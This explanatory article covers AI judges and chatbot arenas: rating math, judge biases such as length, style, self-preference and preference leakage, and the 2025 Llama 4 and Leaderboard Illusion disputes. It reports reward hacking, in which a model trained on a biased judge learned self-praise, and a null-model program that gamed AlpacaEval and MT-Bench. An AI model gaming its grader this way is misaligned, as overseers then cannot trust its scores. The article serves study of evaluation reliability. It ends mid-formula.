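# AI judges and the models that know who is judging them

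## How AI judges and chatbot arenas turn preferences into scores

An AI judge is a language model that scores other models' answers or picks the better of two. Developers use AI judges because most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. A program can check a sum or a multiple-choice letter, but not whether a travel post about Hawaii is any good. Human readers can judge the post, but they are slower and more expensive. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI judges now rank chatbots, filter training data, check the actions of autonomous agents and supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own output.

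The candidate is the model being judged. A grader is anything that scores a model's output, whether an AI judge, a person, a program or a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer). A grader's verdict is easiest to interpret when the candidate would give any reader the same answer. This has become harder to guarantee because candidates now have several ways to learn who is judging them.

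### One answer or two

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of AI judges and described the two formats that still dominate. In single-answer grading, the judge reads a question and one answer, then gives a score. In pairwise comparison, it reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. Either format can include a reference solution, which matters most in mathematics. In a test with ten mathematics questions, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when it was given a reference solution.

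Scoring fifty candidates takes fifty judgments per question, while comparing every pair takes 1,225. But scores depend on the judge's internal scale, and they can shift when someone replaces the judge with a newer model. The two formats can also rank the same answers differently. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when it sees them side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, a pattern that a single ranking cannot represent.

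MT-Bench, one of two benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues introduced, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, roleplay, coding and the humanities. A typical pair asks for a travel post and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each of the 160 replies out of ten, and the average is the tested model's score.

Chatbot Arena, the second benchmark, uses people. A visitor to the website types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes. The site reveals the models' names only afterwards. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) announced the site in May 2023 with a ranking of nine models based on 4,700 votes, counting only those cast while the names were hidden. By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues,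 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). An arena-style comparison, in which a voter picks between two answers to the same prompt, works equally well with an AI judge as the voter.

The 2023 study mainly tested whether an AI judge could stand in for the voter. Six models answered the MT-Bench questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. When GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner, they picked the same one 85% of the time. Two people agreed 81% of the time, and chance would give 50%. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people, compared with 33% for chance. On a sample of 3,000 Arena votes, GPT-4 matched the crowd's decisive picks 87% of the time.

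This persuaded people because human preference was the standard that everyone wanted to approximate, and GPT-4 seemed to disagree with a person no more often than a second person would. It was also fast and cheap, and it could produce explanations for its verdicts. In June 2023, LMSYS, the organisation behind the Arena, listed the MT-Bench scores GPT-4 had assigned beside ratings from 42,000 human votes in its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023).

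The agreement figures are weaker evidence than they seem, though. The 85% excludes ties, which removed more than a third of the votes, and the study counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers swapped places. Agreement also rose from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and the six candidates ranged from a raw base model to GPT-4 itself. When labellers who had disagreed with GPT-4 read its reasoning, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The reasoning may have pointed out something they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive. The study also measured agreement only on ordinary answers, not on answers written with GPT-4 in mind.

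The human votes are imperfect. Chiang and colleagues had experts re-judge 160 Arena battles and check the facts. The experts agreed with the crowd in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. The gap came mostly from voters who overlooked factual errors.

### From votes to ratings

A pile of votes becomes a ranking through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor one number and predicts each contest from the difference between two numbers. On the 400-point scale familiar from chess, the chance that candidate A beats candidate B is

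P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Only the gap enters the formula. Add 500 points to every model and no prediction changes, so a rating of 1500 means nothing by itself. The formula is simpler still as a win-lose ratio, the number of wins divided by the number of losses, which equals 10^(gap/400). For a gap of 14 points, 14/400 is 0.035, and 10^0.035 is about 1.08. The stronger model wins 1.08 times for each loss, or 52% of the time. For a gap of 100 points the ratio is 10^0.25, about 1.78, which comes to 64%.

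| Rating gap | Win-lose ratio of the stronger model | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 1.01 | 50.3% |
| 14 | 1.08 | 52.0% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 10.00 | 90.9% |

The Arena originally computed these ratings with the Elo system from chess. After each game, Elo adjusts both players' ratings in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. In the Arena's code, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces, the constant of proportionality is 4, so a model that beats an equally rated opponent gains two points. Elo gives recent games more weight than old ones, which suits chess players because their skill changes, but most models on the site never change. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update, therefore announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the ratings at once by finding those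 that make the full history of votes most probable. The order of the games no longer matters, and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, still ranks models with Bradley-Terry and has added an extension that adjusts for the style of the answers.

The gaps at the top of the ranking are now small. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026 and Gemini 4 Neon third with 1513, which is the 14-point gap in the example. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another.

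Sampling error is about the same size. In early September, IT之家 reported that the leader had 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes and the runner-up had 1505 ± 4 from 72,099. Arena, as the company now calls itself, accounts for this by showing a range of possible ranks beside each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of rivals whose error intervals lie entirely above its own, and two models tie if their ranges overlap.

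With margins this thin, a small unfair advantage can change the ranking. If some trick raised a candidate's win-lose ratio by 8% against every opponent, its rating would rise by about 14 points, which was the gap between third place and first in November. This effect would not show up in an error interval, which covers only random variation in who voted on what.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI judge's score as a sum of three parts:

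score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is error that varies from one verdict to the next, and it averages out over many verdicts. Bias is a consistent reward or penalty for something other than quality, so collecting more verdicts does not reduce it.

In a comparison the judge in effect subtracts one score from the other:

score(A) − score(B) = [quality(A) − quality(B)] + [bias(A) − bias(B)] + noise

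If the bias is the same for both answers, the middle term is zero, so a judge that marks every answer two points too low still ranks them correctly.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters had become harder to please, but the ranking held because they judged both answers more harshly. Absolute scores do change as voters become stricter, so a verdict of "bad" from 2023 is not equivalent to one from a year later.

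Most biases of AI judges, however, favor particular features, such as length or a certain layout, rather than lowering every score by the same amount. Such a bias cancels out only if the candidates' answers show the feature equally. Suppose a judge adds half a point to any answer that praises itself, and two candidates each do so in one answer out of ten. Both gain 0.05 points on average, so the comparison is fair. If one of them starts praising itself in nine answers out of ten, it gains 0.45 points on average and leads by 0.40, though neither the judge nor the quality of the answers has changed. A candidate that has found such a bias can exploit it, which it can't do with noise.

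Wang and colleagues deliberately created nearly this situation. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the scores of an AI judge, and in some runs added a half-point bonus for a chosen feature such as self-praise. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, before training. Training without the bonus raised this to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1, even as the score used for training kept rising. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score a grader gives without achieving what the score was meant to measure. In two of the eight combinations of bias and question set, the model never picked up the rewarded habit, perhaps because it produced the feature too rarely to learn that it earned a bonus.

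### How a candidate can know its judge

Here, a candidate "knows" its judge when information about that judge shapes its answers. This does not imply that the candidate is aware of the judge. The information can reach the candidate by three routes, and blocking each one requires different measures.

The simplest way to inform a candidate model about its judge is to add a line to the prompt that names the judge model or gives the rubric, the written list of criteria the judge will apply. An answer written after the candidate is told the judge's name is called identity-aware. This method is easy to block, and it is also easy to study because an experimenter can add or remove the line while keeping everything else the same.

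Training has a more lasting effect. The Qwen model received no description of its judge, but training on the judge's scores reinforced whatever the judge rewarded. That habit is now in the model's weights and affects every later answer, whoever reads it. A model can also learn a style that a judge prefers without being trained on the judge's scores. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 selected conversations that users had shared. Its MT-Bench score from GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The researchers concluded that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a style that GPT-4 prefers. People may well prefer that style too, so some of the gain was surely real, but the MT-Bench score alone doesn't show how much.

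A candidate can also infer who its judge is, though it may be wrong, from clues such as the wording of a task, a format typical of a well-known test, or a scoring script left in a folder it can read. Deleting the judge's name does not help if other clues still identify the judge.

A developer can have information about the judge that the model lacks. Anyone building a chatbot in 2023 could read that GPT-4 graded MT-Bench and look up the prompt it used. A developer with that information can choose training data to suit the judge, or try several versions and release the one that scores best. The dispute over Arena rankings that followed *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) is also about developers' knowledge, specifically what they could learn about the voters. By contrast, an experiment that puts the judge's name in a prompt tests whether the model itself can use that information while answering.

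### Who is hidden from whom

Arenas blind only the voter, who does not see which models wrote the two answers, so a famous name cannot sway the vote. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations that contained a model's or company's name, since a chatbot that gives its name is no longer anonymous.

Hiding the judge's identity from the candidates is a separate precaution from hiding the candidates' identities from the judge. The difference was easy to overlook with human voters, because a model in the Arena meets a different stranger each time and can learn only the crowd's overall taste. When one AI judge replaces the crowd, every verdict reflects the same tastes, and the judge's name is often published. The candidates may then know exactly who will judge their answers, even if the judge has no idea who wrote them. Withholding the judge's name closes only the first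 of the three routes, because a candidate trained on that judge's scores will still have learned its tastes.

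## 2023 to early 2025: the fixed tastes of AI judges

A candidate model can benefit from knowing its judge only if the judge's tastes stay the same from one answer to the next. From 2023 to early 2025, researchers documented several such tastes. AI judges are influenced by an answer's position in the prompt, its length and its style, and many favour text that they or a related model produced.

### Position, length and style

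Position bias is a tendency to pick an answer because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues measured it by having GPT-3.5 answer each opening MT-Bench question twice, then showing the two similar answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% of the time, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, 24% of the time. In 75% of cases, Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard, since people could not always tell the answers apart either.

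A candidate can do little to exploit this bias because it does not choose where its answer appears. The organiser can also remove most of the effect by counting a verdict as a tie if it changes when the answers swap places, as the MT-Bench study did, or by shuffling the order across many comparisons.

Some AI judges also preferred longer answers, and a candidate model can control the length of its answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items, and put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

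In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues examined how AI judges weigh form against content. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 prompts in which a judge compares each candidate with a fixed baseline model. The judge gave an overall verdict and also assessed correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Across four judges, the style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999 on average, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This does not prove that style caused the verdicts, because a judge that prefers an answer for some other reason may also rate its style higher.

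A second test in the same study gives stronger evidence because the researchers directly altered every answer of one strong candidate and recomputed its score. A sarcastic tone cut the score by 96%, compressing the answers cut it by 63%, and falsifying one important fact in each answer cut it by only 13%. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and a stronger one might have caught more of the errors.

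People share some of these tastes. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) published a version of the Chatbot Arena ranking that adjusts for the length of answers and their use of headers, bold text and lists. Of these, LMSYS found that length had by far the largest effect on votes, but cautioned that longer answers may contain more substance. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar point about AI judges. It separates qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, from the amount of information, and finds that length affects verdicts through the information it adds. A judge can reasonably prefer a more informative answer, but it should not reward length that adds no information.

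### AlpacaEval's correction for length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the candidate model's answer with that of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the candidate's is better. The candidate's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The judge favored longer answers, but the designers did not originally correct for this because people had shown a similar preference. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to make their models' answers far longer than human readers would prefer.

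Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how much a model could gain by giving longer answers. They added an instruction about length to the baseline model's prompt and compared the resulting answers with its ordinary ones. The model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the candidate's answers were as long as the baseline's. The first step is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

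P(judge prefers candidate) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. The three terms are:

- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b, the difference in general strength between the candidate m and the baseline b.
- **Length:** φ × tanh(ΔL / s), where ΔL is the candidate's length minus the baseline's and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this candidate. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one.
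- **Instruction:** (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x, where γ_x describes how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and the ψ values describe how much that difficulty matters for each model.

The second step sets the length term to zero and keeps everything else. The third step computes the resulting probability for each of the 805 instructions and averages these probabilities to get the length-controlled win rate.

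Suppose the model and instruction terms for one instruction add up to 0 and the length term is 0.4. The fitted probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60%. Without the length term it is 50%, so the candidate's whole advantage on that instruction came from length. The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if A scores 30% against B, B scores 70% against A.

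With the correction, changing the baseline model's instructions about length moved its win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models with long answers fell. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a difference of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

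Developers can also exploit the correction itself. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, keeping only those that were good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, so the altered set of answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled one of 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ, the length coefficient, reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The method can also correct for other features, such as lists, but only if someone has identified them and added them to the regression.

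### The null model

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested these safeguards with a null model, a program that ignores the prompt and returns the same text every time. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5%, while the best verified result from a real model was 57.5%. Its raw win rate was 76.9%, and the correction for length added almost ten points because the reply was short. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best model had 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best had 8.96.

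The researchers treated the benchmark questions as secret, so the program had no information about them. But they knew the judging set-up, including the published prompt template, and could send queries to the judge. This access was enough to game the benchmark. Keeping test questions private protects a benchmark against memorised answers, but not against this kind of manipulation when the judge and template are public.

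Replies that merely asked for or claimed a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons, so the judge was not easy to fool in general. The successful reply worked more like a security exploit than an appeal to the judge's tastes, and anyone who read it would have noticed. It is much harder to catch a candidate that answers every question properly but in a style the judge likes.

### Self-preference

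Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality explains. The MT-Bench study found hints of it in 2023. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models, so Zheng and colleagues did not conclude either way.

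*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examined whether a model's preference for its own text is linked to self-recognition, its ability to tell that text from other text. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles. Each model compared its own summaries with those written by the other two models and by people, and was asked either which was better or which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised theirs more than 90% of the time. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

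Panickssery and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations. Judges slightly preferred the summaries the models wrote before fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning had not made the summaries better. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own, whoever had written it. On the other collection, and for Llama 2 on both, the swap made no clear difference. The researchers do not claim to have proved that recognition causes the preference, but the label test shows that some judges react to stated authorship alone, which is one reason to hide it from them.

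A strong model may also favour its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check which answers are correct. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was usually right when it chose its own. In mathematics, 96.57% of its votes for its own answers were correct. But when its own answer was wrong, the judge still chose that answer 86% of the time.

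Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge wrote the correct answer to 95 of 100 such problems. If it votes for itself on all 95 and on four of the other five, 95 of its 99 votes for itself (96%) are justified. But it has failed in four of the five cases where its answer was wrong. Judges did better in these cases when they wrote a long chain of reasoning before the verdict.

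Even the 86% may not be pure self-preference. A judge that got a problem wrong probably does not know the right answer, and it might back the same mistake from any author. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared how a judge votes on its own answer with how it votes when another model's answer takes its place. Only 51% of the examples from earlier studies remained statistically significant, but these accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference. Lack of knowledge thus seems to explain many individual cases but only a small part of the overall effect.

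Because open-ended questions have no answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of a panel of three other AI judges as a stand-in for true quality. Its DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave them 50.0% and the panel gave them 54.5%. Qwen rated its answers higher than Llama did, but its DBG score was −2.2 percentage points, so if anything it underrated them.

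By this measure, small models are the most biased. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B favoured itself by 21.6 points and the 70-billion-parameter version by 0.4. The panel agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 sample pairs, so panel error could easily account for a score near zero, but it is less likely to account for 21.6. Much of the smaller model's bias depended on style. Another model rewrote both sides' answers in the same style, and with that model left out of the panel, the score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

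### Preference leakage

If a judge likes its own style, it may also like that style in a model that has learned it. Developers often train new models on answers written by a stronger one, and they often choose the same strong model as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this problem its name. Preference leakage is a judge's favour towards candidates trained on data from that judge or a related model. Li and colleagues call the model that writes the training data the generator and the model trained on it the student, and they distinguish three ways in which a generator and a judge can be related:

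- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers built it by fine-tuning the other model or by training on its output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the students against one another. They used base models as students because a finished chatbot might already have been trained on another model's output.

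The leakage score compares two models, i and j, that serve both as generators and as judges. Let WR(i,j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of i, and let AVG(i) be the average of WR(i,i) and WR(i,j). Then

leakage score = ½ × [(WR(i,i) − AVG(i)) / AVG(i) + (WR(j,j) − AVG(j)) / AVG(j)]

Suppose each student wins 60% of the time when its own generator is the judge and 40% when the other model is. Each average is 50%, so each fraction is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%, and the leakage score is also 20%. If each student's win rate is the same under both judges, the score is zero.

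For students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% between Llama and Gemini. For the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, it was 27.9% and 21.9%. Between GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero for both students. The score measures only how far two judges differ, so any taste they share cancels out, and a score near zero does not show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between generator and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

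| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The inheritance results matter most for anyone trying to trace the problem. In those runs, the student learned from an intermediate model trained on the judge's text, and it kept almost all of the advantage without training on that text itself. The score also rose steadily with the share of the generator's text in the training data, and there was no threshold below which the advantage disappeared. Students that imitated the generator's answers reached the 23.6% in the table, whereas students that learned from its choices between pairs of answers reached only 5.2%. Reinforcement learning on a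 judge's scores, which became common in 2025 and 2026, differs from both methods.

Leakage does not seem to depend on judges recognizing their students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify those answers, their accuracy was around chance or below. The answers did contain traces of their source, and a small classifier could identify which of three generators had taught the student with 82.4% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. A judge can therefore respond to familiar features without being able to identify their source. The same mechanism could explain part of self-preference.

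The effect on real leaderboards is harder to establish, because few developers disclose whose output they trained on. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which learned from ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, with its GPT-4 judge, than on the human-voted Arena. Three models are too few to be conclusive. They also found that adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples cut a measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3, while instructing the judge to be fair did not help.

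### Which tastes remain in judges of 2025 and 2026

Position bias has nearly vanished from some judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench with each pair of answers in both orders, and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Repeating a judgment does not expose this bias, as Qwen 3 8B was among the judges that almost always gave the same verdict when asked again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that five newer language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places.

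The old preference for length has weakened even more. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and for every one the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They measured this on ordinary answers, not deliberately padded ones. Lukassen and colleagues point out that a judge may take padding for thoroughness or for long-windedness. A candidate that knows which can adjust its answers to suit the judge.

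Cheaper judges may bring the older problems back. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models. These return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text, and cost about one thirty-seventh as much. All eight showed position bias. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

Other biases remain common in judges from 2024 and 2025. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve of them and finds that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet is highly susceptible to several. Judges' explanations often don't reveal such biases. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented dates to pairs of answers and then swapped the dates. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose an answer 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 rather than 1950, but never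 mentioned the date in its reasons. Two of the six judges often mentioned the date on factual questions, but rarely or never did when judging creative writing.

Some AI judges still favour their own answers, but others are now biased against them. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between their own answers and others of equal quality, which two separate AI judges had scored within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Each model saw the pairs in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline: how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against itself, choosing its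 own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral. More capable models were not reliably fairer.

This method does not separate a judge's preference for itself from a preference for its own style. The baseline counts each outside pair once in each direction, so it mostly reflects how consistent a judge is when the order changes. A judge that prefers bulleted lists and also writes them will appear to favour itself. The distinction hardly matters for a candidate tailoring its answers to the judge, because it can copy the lists either way.

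The size of preference leakage in current judges is less certain. The main measurements by Li and colleagues come from judges released in 2024, and the score varied so much between pairs of judges that applying the figures to newer models is risky.

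## April 2025: when the judge is a crowd of voters

Like AI judges, the voters in Chatbot Arena have fixed tastes, including a preference for long answers that LMSYS measured in August 2024. A developer that knows these tastes can train a model to suit them, or enter several versions and publish the one voters like best. Both practices led to public disputes in April 2025.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two models of its Llama 4 family on 5 April 2025. The launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised the larger one, Maverick, with an Arena score of 1417, but credited that score to an "experimental chat version", which ranked second on Arena. The Maverick that anyone could download was a different version, and testers soon reported that it performed noticeably worse than the Arena score had led them to expect.

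LMArena, which ran the site, responded that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted model was customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The model consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then added the downloadable version to the site, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd. Many models had nearly the same score, so the fall of thirty places reflects a smaller difference in score than it might suggest.

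A Meta spokesperson called the submission a "chat optimized version" and said that the company experimented with all kinds of custom variants, according to a news report preserved by the AI Incident Database. The submission did not explicitly break the Arena's rules, according to the same report. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed the mixed results on software that needed time to settle. But visitors to the Arena make up their own questions, so a developer can do well there without the test questions if it knows what kind of answer visitors prefer.

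In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview with Meta's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought up the released model's rank, which by then was 35th. Zuckerberg replied that it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He also said that optimising too much for such benchmarks had led Meta astray, because the benchmarks' users ask for different things than people who use Meta's own assistant. Zuckerberg had a motive to play down a low ranking, but Meta was in a position to know how much work the tuning took.

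Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Both versions came from the same model, so the episode suggests how far tuning for voters can move a model in the rankings. We can't tell how much of the difference was real improvement, because Meta did not publish the tuning method and a version that chats more pleasantly may be better for people who want to chat. The clearer problem is that people who chose Maverick for its rank could not download the version that held that rank.

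### Private tests and unequal data

Later that month, researchers from the Canadian AI developer Cohere and several universities released *The Leaderboard Illusion*, before presenting it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, using data from about two million battles and old copies of the ranking. The researchers disclose that Cohere's own models compete in the Arena, and say they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

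LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* stated that anyone could audit the ranking with the data it released, but the researchers found that this data left out battles with unreleased models. So they collected 5,864 battles themselves between January and March 2025, asking each anonymous model who it was and who had trained it. Some models gave unclear answers, so the counts are approximate. The questions should not have affected the ranking, because LMArena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity. Dishonest voters can use similar tricks to recognise a model and vote for it every time.

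The researchers found 27 private models from Meta before the Llama 4 launch, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Another 16 from Meta appeared only on a separate ranking for models that handle images. They found none from academic labs. LMArena published scores only for models that the public could use, so a developer could test many versions, release the best one and never disclose the others' scores.

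Private tests also give developers data, because a developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt sent to that model. Cohere's share of the Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could ask LMArena for only 20% of the data from its model's battles. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them.

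Part of the imbalance came from how often each model appeared. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google took part in about 34% of the sampled battles, while no model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI exceeded 3.4%. Many older models rarely appeared. In seven weeks of March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer, although LMArena listed only 47 as retired. Dropping older models from battles can also distort the ranking, because the kinds of questions people ask change over time and a retired model's rating reflects only those asked while it was active.

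Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. To see what such data is worth, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times on the same budget, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena battles. They then compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the Arena:

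| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on the knowledge test MMLU fell slightly. The training therefore taught the model something specific to Arena-style prompts. But GPT-4o rather than people judged these comparisons, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how the training would affect human votes.

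### The best of ten

The study's most disputed claim concerns a developer that tests several variants of a model and publishes the best one. The researchers simulated this by drawing each variant's score from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 1200. They recorded the highest score, repeated this 100 times for every number of variants from one to fifty, and averaged the results. They report that with ten variants, the best score averaged about 100 points above the mean.

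The size of this gain depends on how much the variants differ. For N independent draws from a normal distribution,

expected best score = mean + c(N) × σ

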